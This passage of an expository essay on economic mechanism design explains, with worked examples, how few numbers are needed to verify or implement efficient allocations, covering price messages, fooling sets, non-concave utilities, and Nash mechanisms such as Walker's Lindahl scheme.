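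Segal's example of one object and two agents, who each value it at 0, 1, 2 or 3, illustrates the method. The agents have equal valuations in four environments. If both agents accepted the same message at valuations (1, 1) and (2, 2), they would also accept it at (1, 2), where agent 2 should get the object, and at (2, 1), where agent 1 should. No single outcome is right in both cases. The four environments therefore need four different messages, which take two bits, so Segal's two-bit mechanism is the shortest possible.

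If the valuations can be any numbers between 0 and 1, the environments with equal valuations form a line, so the agents need at least one real number. Accepting a small loss helps only a little. If the planner will accept giving the object to someone whose valuation is within ε of the highest, environments on the line that are more than ε apart still need different messages, so the agents need roughly log₂(1/ε) bits.

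The mixing argument also shows that agents must reveal a price even if their messages do not mention one. Suppose the possible utility functions are concave and differentiable, and some message proves that an allocation in which everyone gets something is efficient. If agent 1 accepted the message under two functions with different slopes at x₁, agent 2's slope at x₂ would have to equal both, which is impossible. So all the functions under which agent 1 accepts the message have the same slope at x₁. That slope is the price, and anyone who knows the acceptance rules can work it out from the message.

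Segal proves a general version of this for exchange economies. He starts with any message that verifies an allocation and widens it by letting as many types of agent 1 as possible accept it while the allocation remains efficient. He then does the same for each other agent in turn. In an economy with smooth convex preferences, this always ends with a price message. The argument needs no regularity condition because it compares messages by the environments in which agents accept them, without counting numbers.

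Agents also learn nothing from the price that they could not learn from an efficient allocation. Segal observes that an agent who knows an allocation is efficient can calculate the others' marginal values from its own marginal value. For example, if agent 1 were told only that receiving 1 unit is part of an efficient allocation, it could conclude that everyone's marginal value was 1.

Prices cannot verify every goal a planner might have. Segal considers a planner who wants the winner of an object to pay the loser half its value, so that both end up equally well off. A winner whose valuation rose would still accept the old price, even though the payment should have risen. In the example with 9 units, agents 1, 2 and 3 get values of 2, 8 and 8, and a planner could give each a net utility of 6 by having agents 2 and 3 each pay 2 to agent 1. Slopes do not reveal these values, so the oracle would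 also have to announce them and each agent would have to confirm their own, but six numbers would still be enough.

### Many goods and no common measure of value

The classical results do not assume quasilinear utility, which we used to keep the example simple. In an *exchange economy*, n agents trade L goods. Each agent starts with an endowment of the goods and cares only about the bundle they end up with. Agents' utilities have no common unit, so the planner cannot add them up and looks instead for a *Pareto efficient* allocation, meaning that no reallocation can benefit one agent without hurting another.

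The verifying message is a *Walrasian equilibrium*, named after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. It consists of prices and trades. Only relative prices matter, so the price of good 1 can be set to 1, which leaves L − 1 prices. Each agent's purchases must cost as much as their sales bring in, so the trade in good 1 follows from the other L − 1. The last agent's trades follow from everyone else's, since whatever one agent buys another must sell. The total is

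(L − 1) + (n − 1)(L − 1) = n(L − 1).

With 3 agents and 4 goods, the message contains 3 prices and 6 trades, for a total of 9 numbers. The formula also covers the example with 9 units if we count money as a second good, so 3 agents need 3 numbers.

Agent i accepts if, at the proposed bundle, the marginal utility of each good divided by the marginal utility of good 1 equals that good's price. Because utility functions are concave, a bundle that passes this local test is the best the agent can afford. Suppose some other allocation made one agent better off and none worse off. That agent's new bundle must cost more than the old one, or the agent would have chosen it. No other agent's new bundle can cost less than their old one, because agents always want more and could have spent the difference on something better. The new bundles would therefore cost more in total than the old ones, which is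 impossible because both allocations contain the same goods. Unanimous acceptance therefore proves that the allocation is Pareto efficient. It also proves that nobody is worse off than with their endowment, since every agent can afford to keep it.

For the lower bound, economists use *Cobb-Douglas* utility functions, in which agent i's utility is the product of the quantities xᵢₖ of each good k, each raised to a positive power αᵢₖ. Each agent's powers add up to 1, so L − 1 of them are free. Let everyone's endowment be one unit of each good. An agent who received none of some good would have a utility of zero, which is less than the endowment provides, so everyone must receive some of every good.

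Pareto efficiency then requires all agents to have the same ratios of marginal utilities:

(αᵢₖ/αᵢ₁) · (xᵢ₁/xᵢₖ) = pₖ for every agent i and good k.

If all agents accepted the same message in two of these economies, they would also accept it in every economy that combines agents from the two. As before, comparing one agent from the second economy with the others from the first shows that both economies have the same pₖ. The ratios αᵢₖ/αᵢ₁ are then the same in both, and because each agent's powers add up to 1, the powers are the same too. The Cobb-Douglas economies are therefore a fooling set with n(L − 1) dimensions. For 3 agents and 4 goods, the set has 9 dimensions and the Walrasian message has 9 numbers, so no mechanism that satisfies a suitable regularity condition can use fewer numbers.

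How many numbers the message needs depends on the planner's exact goal. If the planner wanted only Pareto efficiency, the message could have no numbers, because giving everything to agent 1 is always Pareto efficient, provided agent 1 always wants more. Economists exclude this solution either by ruling out dictatorial allocations, as Segal does, or by requiring that nobody end up worse off than with their endowment. A planner who wanted to be able to verify every Pareto efficient allocation in which everyone gets some of each good, and not just one per economy, would need more than n(L − 1) numbers. Segal puts the requirement at nL − 1, which is 11 for 3 agents and 4 goods, because the trades no longer have to balance each agent's budget at a fixed endowment.

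The Walrasian message gets longer as the number of agents grows, but each agent deals with the same number of prices and trades. With 1,000 consumers and 100 goods, the message has 99,000 numbers, and each consumer deals with 99 prices and 99 trades.

### From Hayek's claim to Jordan's theorem

The idea that prices reduce the communication needed is older than any of these proofs. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asks what happens when tin becomes scarce. Users of tin need to know to use less of it, but not whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. A higher price is enough to make them cut back, and the effect spreads to substitutes for tin and to products made from it. Hayek thought the most significant fact about the price system was "how little the individual participants need to know" to act correctly, and he compared producers to engineers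 watching the hands of a few dials.

Hayek took part in a dispute over central planning. Maskin (2015), in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*, recounts that Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner believed a planner could replicate the market and even correct its failures, while Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied that any other system could match the market. The dispute directly inspired Hurwicz to develop mechanism design.

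The standard welfare theorems could not settle whether Hayek was right about communication. Segal points out that the first theorem shows that prices are sufficient to verify efficiency, but not that they are necessary. The second shows that suitable prices exist for an efficient allocation given full information about the economy, but a planner with that information could impose the allocation without prices. Testing Hayek's claim required comparing prices with every other mechanism that leaves knowledge of preferences dispersed.

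Segal credits the n(L − 1) lower bound to two papers, Mount and Reiter (1974) and Hurwicz (1977), which both assume a form of continuity. Walker (1977) showed that the answer depends on how one defines informational size. Marschak lists Osana's *On the informational size of message spaces for resource allocation processes* (1978) among several later works that established lower bounds and found price mechanisms that attain them.

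These results left open whether a quite different mechanism could use equally few numbers. Jordan (1982), in *The competitive allocation process is informationally efficient uniquely*, proved that the competitive process is the only decentralised mechanism for exchange economies that meets four conditions. The mechanism must reach Pareto efficient allocations, leave every consumer at least as well off as with their endowment, satisfy certain regularity conditions, and have a message space of the smallest dimension that the first three conditions allow.

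The condition on endowments is essential. If everyone's endowment is known, a planner could first move fixed amounts of goods from some agents to others and then let them trade at Walrasian prices. The outcome would be Pareto efficient and the messages would be just as short, but some agents might end up worse off than they began. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism in Economies with Production* (Tian, 2006) extended both minimality and uniqueness to economies in which firms produce goods.

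Maskin presents the theorems of Mount, Reiter and Jordan as confirming Hayek's claim for economies in which nobody's consumption directly affects anyone else. He counts each consumer's numbers separately. In a market with r goods, a consumer reports r − 1 trades and needs to know r − 1 prices, and any other Pareto efficient mechanism requires consumers to report and know at least as much. This result too depends on excluding mechanisms that give everything to one person. If a non-market mechanism is efficient and also leaves nobody worse off than at the start, consumers must report more or know more than they would in a market.

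The theorems do less to settle the dispute over planning. They concern how many numbers messages contain, regardless of who announces the prices, so by that measure a planning office that posted Walrasian prices and collected orders would do exactly as well as a market. Chander (1983), in *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation Processes*, even analysed a process based on Taylor's ideas for planning a socialist economy and showed that no Pareto efficient decentralised process with similar properties has a message space of lower dimension. Chander also found that "parametric" processes can in general be more decentralised than others. In parametric communication, as Segal describes it, agents hear a public message and then choose their own allocations privately.

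### Finding the message

Agents have to find a verifying message themselves, because no oracle supplies it. The lower bounds still apply to finding an efficient allocation, because any exchange that finds one also verifies it. The upper bounds do not apply, because agents may have to send many numbers before they arrive at the n(L − 1) numbers that everyone accepts.

Finding the right price is easy when there is one good. The planner announces a price, the agents reply with the quantities they would buy, and the planner raises the price if the total exceeds 9 and lowers it if the total falls short. In the example, the agents together demand 9/λ² units at price λ. If the planner knows that the right price is between 0.5 and 2, it might start at the midpoint, 1.25, where the agents ask for only 5.76 units. It then tries 0.875, where they ask for 11.76, and keeps halving the interval. After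 ten rounds the interval is about 0.0015 wide, but the agents have sent thirty quantities and the planner still has only an approximation to a message of three numbers.

Adjusting prices in this way also works quickly with many goods if they are *gross substitutes*, meaning that a rise in the price of one never reduces demand for another. Speed is not guaranteed for allocation problems in general. Segal reports that finding an outcome can take exponentially more bits than verifying it. The gap is at most exponential, because a planner can try every possible message in turn. If a verifying message has b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ messages to try, and each of the n agents answers yes or no to each, for at most n·2ᵇ bits in total.

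The example also assumes that agents accept or reject honestly, according to their true marginal values. But agent 2 could gain by answering as if b were 1.6 and holding out for a lower price, just as agent 2 could gain by misreporting the curve when the planner charged the common marginal value. Maskin cites a 1979 theorem by Peter Hammond for economies with so many consumers that no single one can affect prices. In such economies, honest answers are in each consumer's own interest, and every Pareto efficient mechanism with that property leads to the same trades as a market. The theorem doesn't apply to three agents sharing 9 units, because each of them can move the price.

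## Why the saving depends on concavity

A farmer whose crop dies with less than 4 units of water gains almost nothing from the first 3 units and a great deal from the fourth, so the farmer's utility function is increasing but not concave. When utility functions aren't concave, checking one slope per agent can approve a bad allocation. Suppose two agents share the 9 units and each values x units at x². If each receives 4.5 units, both have a marginal value of 9, so the allocation passes the check at a price of 9. But it creates a total value of 40.5, the lowest of any division of the 9 units, while giving everything to either agent creates 81.

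Honest agents could repair the test by comparing the proposed quantity with every other quantity they could buy at the announced price. If they all accepted, that would prove the allocation efficient whatever their utility functions, because their comparisons would add up to the same inequality. The repaired test works in this example because, at a price of 9 per unit, one agent is willing to buy all 9 units and the other is willing to buy none. But concavity also guaranteed that some price per unit would get everyone to agree, and without it some environments have no such price.

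### Pairs of agents for whom every division is efficient

Let agent 1 have any continuous increasing utility function u with u(0) = 0, and give agent 2 the partner function

ũ(y) = u(9) − u(9 − y).

Agent 2's value for y units is what agent 1 would lose by giving up y of the 9 units. If agent 1 receives x units and agent 2 receives the rest, the total value is u(x) + [u(9) − u(x)] = u(9) for every x, so every division is efficient.

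For example, the partner of u(x) = 6√x is ũ(y) = 18 − 6√(9 − y), and the total is always 18. If agent 1 gets 4 units and agent 2 gets 5, both marginal values are 1.5. But at a price of 1.5 per unit, agent 2 would pay 7.5 for units worth 6 and would rather buy nothing. No other division or price works. Agent 2's function is convex, so agent 2 wants either nothing or all 9 units. Agent 2 can't get all 9, because agent 1 wants some at any price. That leaves giving all 9 to agent 1, who will take them only at a price of at most 1 per unit, and at that price agent 2 wants all 9 as well.

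These pairs form a fooling set. Suppose the pair (u, ũ) and another such pair (w, w̃) both accept some message, and let x be the quantity it assigns to agent 1. Since each agent sees only their own type, the mixed pairs (u, w̃) and (w, ũ) accept it too, so x must be efficient for them. If agent 1 receives z units, the total values in the mixed pairs are

u(z) − w(z) + w(9) and w(z) − u(z) + u(9).

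So x must maximise both u − w and w − u. The difference u − w then has its highest and lowest values at x, so it is constant. Since u and w both start at zero, they are identical.

Each increasing function u therefore needs its own message, so the message space must be at least as large as the set of all such functions. That set has infinite dimension because it contains piecewise-linear curves with K independent slopes for every K. A regularity condition must also prevent agents from encoding many numbers in one. Nisan and Segal, who call ũ the "dual utility" of u, prove that their measure of dimension does this. The messages for two different pairs (u, ũ) differ in meaning by at least a quarter of the largest gap between the two functions u, so the agents cannot encode the functions in a space of lower dimension.

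Requiring smooth utility functions doesn't help, because the partner of a smooth function is equally smooth. Adding more agents doesn't help either, since the extra agents might have no use for the good. The agents in this argument are honest, so incentives don't cause the difficulty. With two agents, no mechanism can do much better than having agent 1 report a whole curve and letting agent 2 choose the division.

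The construction fails when both agents' functions must be concave. The partner's marginal value at y is u′(9 − y). If u′ falls as agent 1 gets more, the partner's marginal value rises as agent 2 gets more, so the partner of a strictly concave function is convex. Both functions can be concave only if u′ is constant, which leaves the linear functions u(x) = sx, each of which is its own partner. The fooling set then shrinks from a space of functions to a line, with the slope s as its only parameter. (For concave functions, the family 2b√x remains the better fooling set.)

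### From a price line to a price schedule

Suppose a message assigns x units to agent 1 and the rest to agent 2, whose utility function is now any increasing function v. If agent 1 received z units instead, agent 1 would gain G(z) = u(z) − u(x) and agent 2 would lose L(z) = v(9 − x) − v(9 − z). The proposal is efficient if no gain exceeds the corresponding loss. Neither agent knows both curves, but a price schedule P can separate them:

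G(z) ≤ P(z) ≤ L(z) for every z.

Here P(z) is the amount agent 1 would pay agent 2 to move from x to z. Agent 1 checks the left-hand inequality and agent 2 checks the right-hand one.

If both utility functions are concave, G is a concave curve and L is a convex curve that lies on or above G and touches it at x. A straight line always fits between two such curves, and its slope is the price. For a partner pair, G and L coincide everywhere, so P must equal both, and announcing P means announcing agent 1's entire utility function.

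Nisan and Segal prove that such a schedule can be constructed from any message that verifies efficiency, even if the message contains no prices. Let P(z) be the least upper bound of agent 1's gain at z over all the utility functions with which agent 1 would accept the message. The proposal must be efficient when any of these functions is paired with any function with which agent 2 would accept, so P(z) cannot exceed agent 2's loss at z under any of agent 2's accepting functions.

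The schedule is generally *nonlinear*, because the price of a unit depends on how many units the agent already has, and *personalised*, because different agents face different schedules. In the 6√x example, the first 5 units together cost agent 1 about 13.42 but agent 2 only 6.

Segal reaches the same contrast by widening messages until no more types can accept them. With convexity, this ends with a straight price line, but without it, agent 1's budget set shrinks until its boundary meets agent 2's indifference curve, which can have almost any shape.

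According to *Nash implementation with little communication* (Segal, 2010), the requirement for more than two agents is a price function for every agent but one. This applies when agents know only their own types. If they all know the whole environment, a mechanism with several stages can avoid it.

### Increasing returns and marginal-cost pricing

Xavier Calsamiglia discovered the problem in 1977, in *Decentralized resource allocation and increasing returns*. He showed that efficient allocation can require an infinite-dimensional message space when firms may have increasing returns, meaning that doubling a firm's inputs more than doubles its output. In the version that Nisan and Segal rederive, one agent's function is concave and the other's is convex. Partner pairs already have this form, so knowing in advance which agent's function is concave doesn't help the planner.

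The planner needs infinitely many numbers when one agent's marginal value falls while the other's rises, because a few points can't show whether the gain curve stays below the loss curve. Convexity alone doesn't cause this problem. If both agents' functions were known to be convex, the best division would give everything to whoever valued all 9 units more, and a single price would be enough to prove it.

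A traditional remedy for increasing returns is marginal-cost pricing, in which a firm charges for each unit what it costs to produce one more. Quinzii, in *Efficiency Of Marginal Cost Pricing Equilibria*, traces the idea to Jules Dupuit in 1844 and Harold Hotelling in 1938, and notes that the firm may then not cover its costs. A firm that spends 100 to set up and 1 on each unit will never recover the 100 if it charges 1 per unit.

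Marginal-cost prices are short messages. *On the Informational Requirements of Decentralized Pareto-Satisfactory Mechanisms* (Tian, 2004) shows that marginal-cost pricing is informationally efficient for classes of non-convex economies in which all its equilibria are Pareto efficient.

A two-agent example shows that finite messages can be enough even when one agent's utility is not concave. Let agent 1's utility be 20x − x², with marginal value 20 − 2x, and let agent 2's be 6y + y²/2, with marginal value 6 + y. If agent 1 gets 5 units and agent 2 gets 4, both marginal values are 10. Suppose the planner knows that agent 1's marginal value always falls by at least 2 per unit and that agent 2's never rises by more than 1 per unit. Moving a unit in either direction then lowers one agent's value by more than it raises the other's. Equal marginal values therefore prove that the allocation is efficient,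 and the message needs to contain only a price and a quantity.

Agent 2 would still refuse to buy 4 units at a price of 10, since they cost 40 and are worth 32. This is the same problem as the firm's loss under marginal-cost pricing. But an honest agent can confirm a marginal value without wanting to trade at that price. The supporting price schedule also still exists. For example, agent 1 could pay 10d − d² for d extra units. The planner doesn't need to be told how the schedule bends, because the known limits on the slopes determine a suitable bend. Partner pairs cannot occur here, because a partner's marginal value would have to rise exactly as fast as agent 1's falls.

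Tian also considers a general class of non-convex economies, in which marginal-cost pricing may have inefficient equilibria. With transfers, every Pareto efficient allocation is among the equilibria, and the message space is still finite-dimensional. Tian contrasts this sharply with Calsamiglia's impossibility result, but the two are compatible because agents in Tian's mechanism may also accept messages for inefficient allocations, whereas the fooling-set argument applies only if acceptance proves efficiency. In the example with x², equal marginal values are consistent with the worst division, so a planner who saw only the accepted message could not tell whether the outcome was efficient.

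Tian (2004), in *Implementation of Marginal Cost Pricing Equilibrium Allocations with Transfers*, designs a mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes are the same as those of (constrained) marginal-cost pricing, even though the planner doesn't know the production possibilities, preferences or endowments. The mechanism extends marginal-cost pricing to agents who act in their own interest, but its outcomes include any inefficient equilibria of marginal-cost pricing.

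### Settling for nearly efficient divisions

Only exact efficiency requires infinitely many numbers. Nisan and Segal show that agents can come close to it with a moderate number of bits if their utility functions are not too steep. They divide the good into small units and have each agent round their values. A rounded increasing function rises in steps, so the agent only has to report where the steps are.

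In the example with a total value of 18, suppose both agents round their values to multiples of 0.18 and divide the good into hundredths of a unit. Each rounded curve has at most 100 steps, and 10 bits are enough to locate a step among 900 hundredths, so each agent sends at most 1,000 bits. Rounding the values reduces the total value by at most 0.36, or 2 percent. Dividing the good into hundredths reduces it a little more, depending on how steep the curves are.

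With staircases, each further decimal place of accuracy multiplies the number of steps by ten, so each agent would need about 10,000 bits instead of 1,000, whereas with prices it adds only a fixed number of bits. Exact efficiency with hundredths of a unit would take 900 real numbers, as many as a full report of one agent's curve.

### When concavity is not enough

With several indivisible items, the counterpart of a concave valuation is a *submodular* one, in which an item adds less value the more items an agent already has. The partner of a submodular valuation is submodular only if both add up a fixed value for each item, just as the partner of a concave function in the divisible case is concave only if both are linear. Nisan and Segal nevertheless find another large fooling set. For two agents and 30 items, they let each of the first 14 items an agent receives add 1/15, the fifteenth between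 1/30 and 1/15, and the sixteenth at most 1/30. The marginal values decline, but the value of each bundle of 15 items can vary almost independently of the others. There are 155,117,520 such bundles, and the agents need at least 155,117,519 numbers to verify an efficient allocation.

If the items are gross substitutes, which is a stronger condition than declining marginal values, 30 prices are enough. The saving therefore depends on whether simple prices can support an efficient allocation. Concavity guarantees that they can for a divisible good, but declining marginal values are not enough to guarantee it for separate items.

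Messages can also be infinite because there are infinitely many goods. Marschak lists three papers that find infinite-dimensional requirements for efficient allocation over time: Hurwicz and Weinberger (1990), Manresa (1993) and Kaganovitch (2000). Water this year and water next year are different goods, because people may value them differently. In an exchange economy with one physical good and T years, the formula n(L − 1) therefore becomes n(T − 1), so two agents need 18 numbers for 10 years and 198 for 100 years. If the horizon is infinite and tastes can vary freely from year to year, no finite list of numbers is enough, even though each utility function is concave, because each dated good may need its own price. Agents could still send short messages if their tastes over the whole future followed a formula with a few unknown constants.

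Marschak also reports that Jordan and Xu (1999) found an infinite-dimensional requirement when a firm's managers maximise expected profit. Uncertainty can cause this even when profit is a concave function of output. Suppose a firm must choose its output a before it knows which of S contingencies will occur. One manager knows the probability pₛ of each contingency, and another knows the price rₛ at which the product would then sell. If production costs a²/2, expected profit is

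aΣpₛrₛ − a²/2,

which is highest at a = Σpₛrₛ.

To build a fooling set, let the prices happen to equal the probabilities, so that rₛ = pₛ. Suppose the managers accept the same message under two different lists of probabilities, p and q. They must then also accept it when one manager's information comes from p and the other's from q, so the same output must be right in every case:

Σpₛ² = Σqₛ² = Σpₛqₛ.

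But then Σ(pₛ − qₛ)² = Σpₛ² − 2Σpₛqₛ + Σqₛ² = 0, so p and q are the same list. Since probabilities add up to 1, the set of possible lists has S − 1 dimensions. If the contingency varies continuously, like next summer's rainfall, no finite number of dimensions is enough.

This model requires infinitely many numbers because of how knowledge is divided. In the water example, each agent knows their own marginal value and can compare it with a price. Here, the expected revenue from one more unit depends on probabilities that one manager knows and prices that the other knows, so neither can calculate it alone.

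## The smallest message spaces for Nash implementation in markets and public goods

Three numbers are enough to verify the efficient division of the 9 units if agents are honest, but selfish agents may lie to get a lower price. The planner therefore needs a game form in which agents who choose messages for their own benefit still arrive at the efficient division. This section assumes that the agents know one another's utility functions, although the planner doesn't, and that they play a Nash equilibrium. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, note that results have been more encouraging for Nash equilibrium than for dominant strategies because Nash equilibrium is a considerably weaker requirement. In a market, the messages often need only one more number when agents are selfish than when they are honest, and with a public good they may need no more.

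### Nash equilibrium as a form of verification

Suppose an oracle announces a list of messages, one for each agent. Agent i accepts the list if, given the others' messages, no other message from i would give i a better outcome. Agent i can check this knowing only the outcome rule and its own utility function. All agents accept exactly when the list is a Nash equilibrium. So a game form that always has an equilibrium, and has only desirable equilibrium outcomes, is also a way to verify desirable outcomes.

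Segal credits this observation to Reichelstein (1984), in *Incentive compatibility and informational requirements*, and to Steven Williams's *Realization and Nash Implementation* (1986). Every lower bound for verification is therefore also a lower bound for game forms in which all agents send their messages simultaneously. With n agents and L goods, such a game form needs at least n(L − 1) numbers to reach Walrasian allocations. If utility functions may be non-concave, it needs infinitely many to guarantee efficiency.

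Williams also worked in the opposite direction, turning verification mechanisms into game forms under certain conditions. He acknowledged that the messages in these game forms were "rather large" compared with those needed for verification, and left open how to make them smaller.

The lower bound may seem surprising, since agents who know the whole environment have little to tell one another. If they were also honest, the planner could ask any one of them for the efficient division of the 9 units, and the answer would take only two numbers. Segal suggests the term "communication cost of selfishness" for the extra communication a Nash mechanism needs.

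### Why one number per agent is not enough in a market

In a game form, the agents' own messages have to convey the price. If the other agents' messages are fixed, the outcomes agent i can reach by varying its message make up i's budget set. The mechanism fails if agent i can use its message to improve the price it pays. For example, if each agent reports only a value of b and pays the resulting common marginal value per unit, agent 2 can lower the price by understating b.

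Healy and Mathevet, in *Designing Stable Mechanisms for Economic Environments*, give a short proof that agents must be unable to affect their own prices. Suppose each of the three agents starts with 3 of the 9 units, and they trade with one another for money. Let P(z) be what agent i pays for a net purchase of z units, given the others' messages. In a Nash equilibrium, agent i's marginal value equals P′(z), the cost of slightly more of the good. In a Walrasian equilibrium, it equals the price p, and the payment is pz. If the Nash equilibrium produces a Walrasian allocation, both conditions hold, so

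P′(z) = p = P(z)/z.

Healy and Mathevet assume that each agent sends one number, that outcomes vary smoothly with messages, and that every combination of messages is an equilibrium in some environment. The equation must then hold at every quantity agent i can reach, which is possible only if P(z) = qz for some constant q. So agent i pays a price q per unit that only the other agents' messages can change.

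This rules out Walrasian mechanisms with one number per agent. All agents must pay the same price, and agent 1's message cannot affect the price agent 1 pays, so it cannot affect anyone's price. The same is true of every other agent's message, so the price can never change. But the price has to be 1 when b = (1, 2, 2) and 2 when b = (2, 4, 4). Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, first proved this result, using more advanced mathematics.

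### A market mechanism with four numbers

With three agents and one good besides money, four numbers are enough. Each agent i sends a number mᵢ, and agent 3 also sends a number s. Agent i's net purchase is mᵢ minus the average of the other two agents' m's, so purchases and sales always balance. Agents 1 and 2 pay s per unit. Agent 3 pays m₁ + m₂ per unit, plus a fine of (s − m₁ − m₂)².

No agent can change its own price. Agent 3 avoids the fine by setting s = m₁ + m₂, so in equilibrium everyone pays the same price. Agent i can buy or sell any quantity at that price by varying mᵢ, so it chooses the quantity at which its marginal value equals the price. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore Walrasian.

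For b = (1, 2, 2), the equilibrium messages are m = (−0.5, 1.5, 1.5) and s = 1. Agent 1 sells 2 units and the others buy 1 each, all at a price of 1, which gives the efficient division (1, 4, 4). If agent 2 sends a lower number, it gets less of the good but still pays 1 per unit, and only agent 3's price falls.

David Schmeidler's earlier mechanism, published in 1980, uses more numbers but is easier to interpret. Each agent announces a price and the trade it wants at that price. Agents who name the same price trade with one another, and if their requests don't balance, the mechanism subtracts the average request from each. With L goods, each agent sends L − 1 prices and L − 1 trades, so n agents send 2n(L − 1) numbers in total, or six in the example.

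In equilibrium all three agents name a price of 1 and request trades of −2, 1 and 1. If agent 2 names 0.9 instead, it has nobody to trade with and keeps its 3 units, which are worth 6.93. If it stays at 1, it pays 1 for an extra unit and has 4 units worth 8, for a net utility of 7. The outcome jumps when an agent changes its price even slightly, whereas in the four-number mechanism the outcome changes smoothly.

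### The minimum for any number of agents and goods

Reiter and Reichelstein show that the smallest message space that implements Walrasian allocations in Nash equilibrium has a dimension of roughly

n(L − 1) + L/(n − 1),

and they construct a mechanism that attains it. The first term is the number needed for verification. The second is the cost of making every agent a price taker, and it shrinks as the number of agents grows.

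A rough count explains the second term. Suppose agents take prices as given in a smooth game form that uses k more numbers than verification does. The equilibrium messages need n(L − 1) degrees of freedom to describe all the Walrasian equilibria, so they can satisfy at most k independent equations, such as s = m₁ + m₂ in the four-number mechanism.

Agent j's message can affect agent i's prices but not agent j's own, and in equilibrium the two agents must face the same prices. Each independent way in which j could move i's prices therefore requires a separate equation to keep the prices equal. So j can move i's prices in at most k independent ways, and the n − 1 agents other than i can together move them in at most k(n − 1) ways. Since all L − 1 relative prices must be able to vary,

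k(n − 1) ≥ L − 1.

The mechanism therefore needs at least (L − 1)/(n − 1) extra numbers, rounded up, which is close to Reiter and Reichelstein's L/(n − 1).

A simpler way to make agents price takers is to have two agents each announce all the prices. The mechanism then charges each of them the prices the other announces. This takes L − 1 extra numbers however many agents there are.

| Agents | Goods | Verification | Nash minimum, rounded up | With all prices announced twice |
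|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 27 | 32 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99,000 | 99,001 | 99,099 |

With 1,000 consumers and 100 goods, allowing for selfish behavior raises the size of the smallest message space only from 99,000 numbers to 99,001. The 99 prices don't have to be announced separately because the messages about consumers' trades can also carry information about prices.

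How many extra numbers are needed also depends on which messages are counted. Hurwicz and Reiter count only messages that can occur in equilibrium. By that measure the four-number mechanism has three dimensions, since s always equals m₁ + m₂ in equilibrium. Segal counts every message agents may send, because messages that never occur in equilibrium may still be needed to eliminate undesirable equilibria. If agent 3 could not choose an s other than m₁ + m₂, it could not set the price for the others.

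These results also require that no agent ends up at the edge of what is feasible. Healy and Mathevet note that if one can, no mechanism can implement Walrasian allocations in Nash equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 gets all 9 units at a price of 1, which is exactly the amount it wants to buy at that price. If its marginal value rose, it would want more than 9 units, and the allocation would no longer be Walrasian at that price. But no mechanism can offer agent 1 more than 9 units, so it would have no better message to send, and the old messages would still be an equilibrium.

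### Public goods and personal prices

A *public good* is one that everyone consumes in the same amount, such as flood protection. Suppose three agents choose a level y of flood protection, which costs 6 per unit. Agent i's value for it is

vᵢ(y) = aᵢy − y²/2, with a = (5, 6, 7).

Agent i's marginal value is aᵢ − y. Since each unit benefits everyone, the efficient level is the one at which the agents' marginal values add up to the cost:

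(5 − y) + (6 − y) + (7 − y) = 6, so y = 4.

At this level the total value is 48 and the cost is 24, leaving a gain of 24. If the agents had to buy protection individually, agent 3 would buy 1 unit and the others would buy none, because their marginal values would already be below 6. The total gain would then be only 10.5.

If the agents shared the cost equally, each would pay 2 per unit, and they would want 3, 4 and 5 units. In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed giving each participant a personal share of the cost and adjusting the shares until everyone wants the same level. In a *Lindahl equilibrium*, these personal prices add up to the cost, and all agents want the same level when each takes its own price as given. Here the prices are 1, 2 and 3. The agents pay 4, 8 and 12 for protection that they value at 12, 16 and 20, so each has a net utility of 8.

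A personal price can be negative. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012), in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, use an example in which the efficient level of the public good is 9 and the prices are 4, −2 and 10. The participant whose price is −2 would prefer a lower level and receives 2 per unit as compensation.

A Lindahl equilibrium with one public good takes n numbers to describe: the level and n − 1 prices, since the last price follows from the cost. A fooling set shows that verification needs at least this many. Suppose all agents accept the same message when their values of a are (a₁, a₂, a₃) and when they are (a₁′, a₂′, a₃′), and the message's outcome is a positive level y. They must also accept it when agent 1 has a₁′ and the others have a₂ and a₃. Since y is efficient in this mixture as well as in the original environment,

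a₁′ + a₂ + a₃ = 6 + 3y = a₁ + a₂ + a₃,

so a₁′ = a₁. The same argument applies to the other agents. Different environments therefore need different messages, and with n agents the set of environments has n dimensions.

This argument uses only the efficient level of the good, so it applies however a mechanism divides the cost. Any mechanism that always finds that level and satisfies a regularity condition needs n numbers. With K public goods whose values add up, the same argument shows that nK numbers are needed. In 2001 Guoqiang Tian extended Jordan's uniqueness theorem for competitive markets to the Lindahl process.

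### Walker's mechanism

Mark Walker found a Nash mechanism that attains this lower bound. In Walker (1981), in *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations*, each agent sends one number mᵢ, which acts as a request to add to or subtract from the level of the good. With three agents and a cost of 6, the level and the prices are

y = m₁ + m₂ + m₃,

q₁ = 2 + m₂ − m₃,

q₂ = 2 + m₃ − m₁,

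q₃ = 2 + m₁ − m₂.

Agent i pays qᵢy. The 2 is an equal share of the cost, and the other two agents' requests determine how much agent i's price differs from it.

Agent i's own request does not appear in qᵢ, so agent i takes its price as given. By changing its request, it can bring about any level it likes. It therefore chooses the level at which its marginal value equals its price:

5 − y = q₁, 6 − y = q₂, 7 − y = q₃.

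The three prices always add up to 6, because each request enters one price with a plus sign and another with a minus sign. Adding the three equations gives 18 − 3y = 6, so y = 4, and the prices are 1, 2 and 3. The price formulas then require

m₂ − m₃ = −1, m₃ − m₁ = 0, m₁ − m₂ = 1.

Since the requests must add up to 4, they are (5/3, 2/3, 5/3).

This is an equilibrium because each agent's request is the best response to the others' requests. For agent 1, the others' requests add up to 7/3 and set the price at 1. Agent 1's utility is therefore 5y − y²/2 − y, which is highest at y = 4, so agent 1's best request is 4 − 7/3 = 5/3. The other two agents maximise 6y − y²/2 − 2y and 7y − y²/2 − 3y, which are also highest at y = 4. No other equilibrium exists because the equations have only one solution.

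If agent 1 lowered its request by 1, the level would fall to 3 and agent 1's net utility would fall from 8 to 7.5. Agent 2's price would rise from 2 to 3, and agent 3's would fall from 3 to 2. The agents would pay 3, 9 and 6, which still add up to the cost of 18. The payments equal the cost for every combination of requests, in or out of equilibrium.

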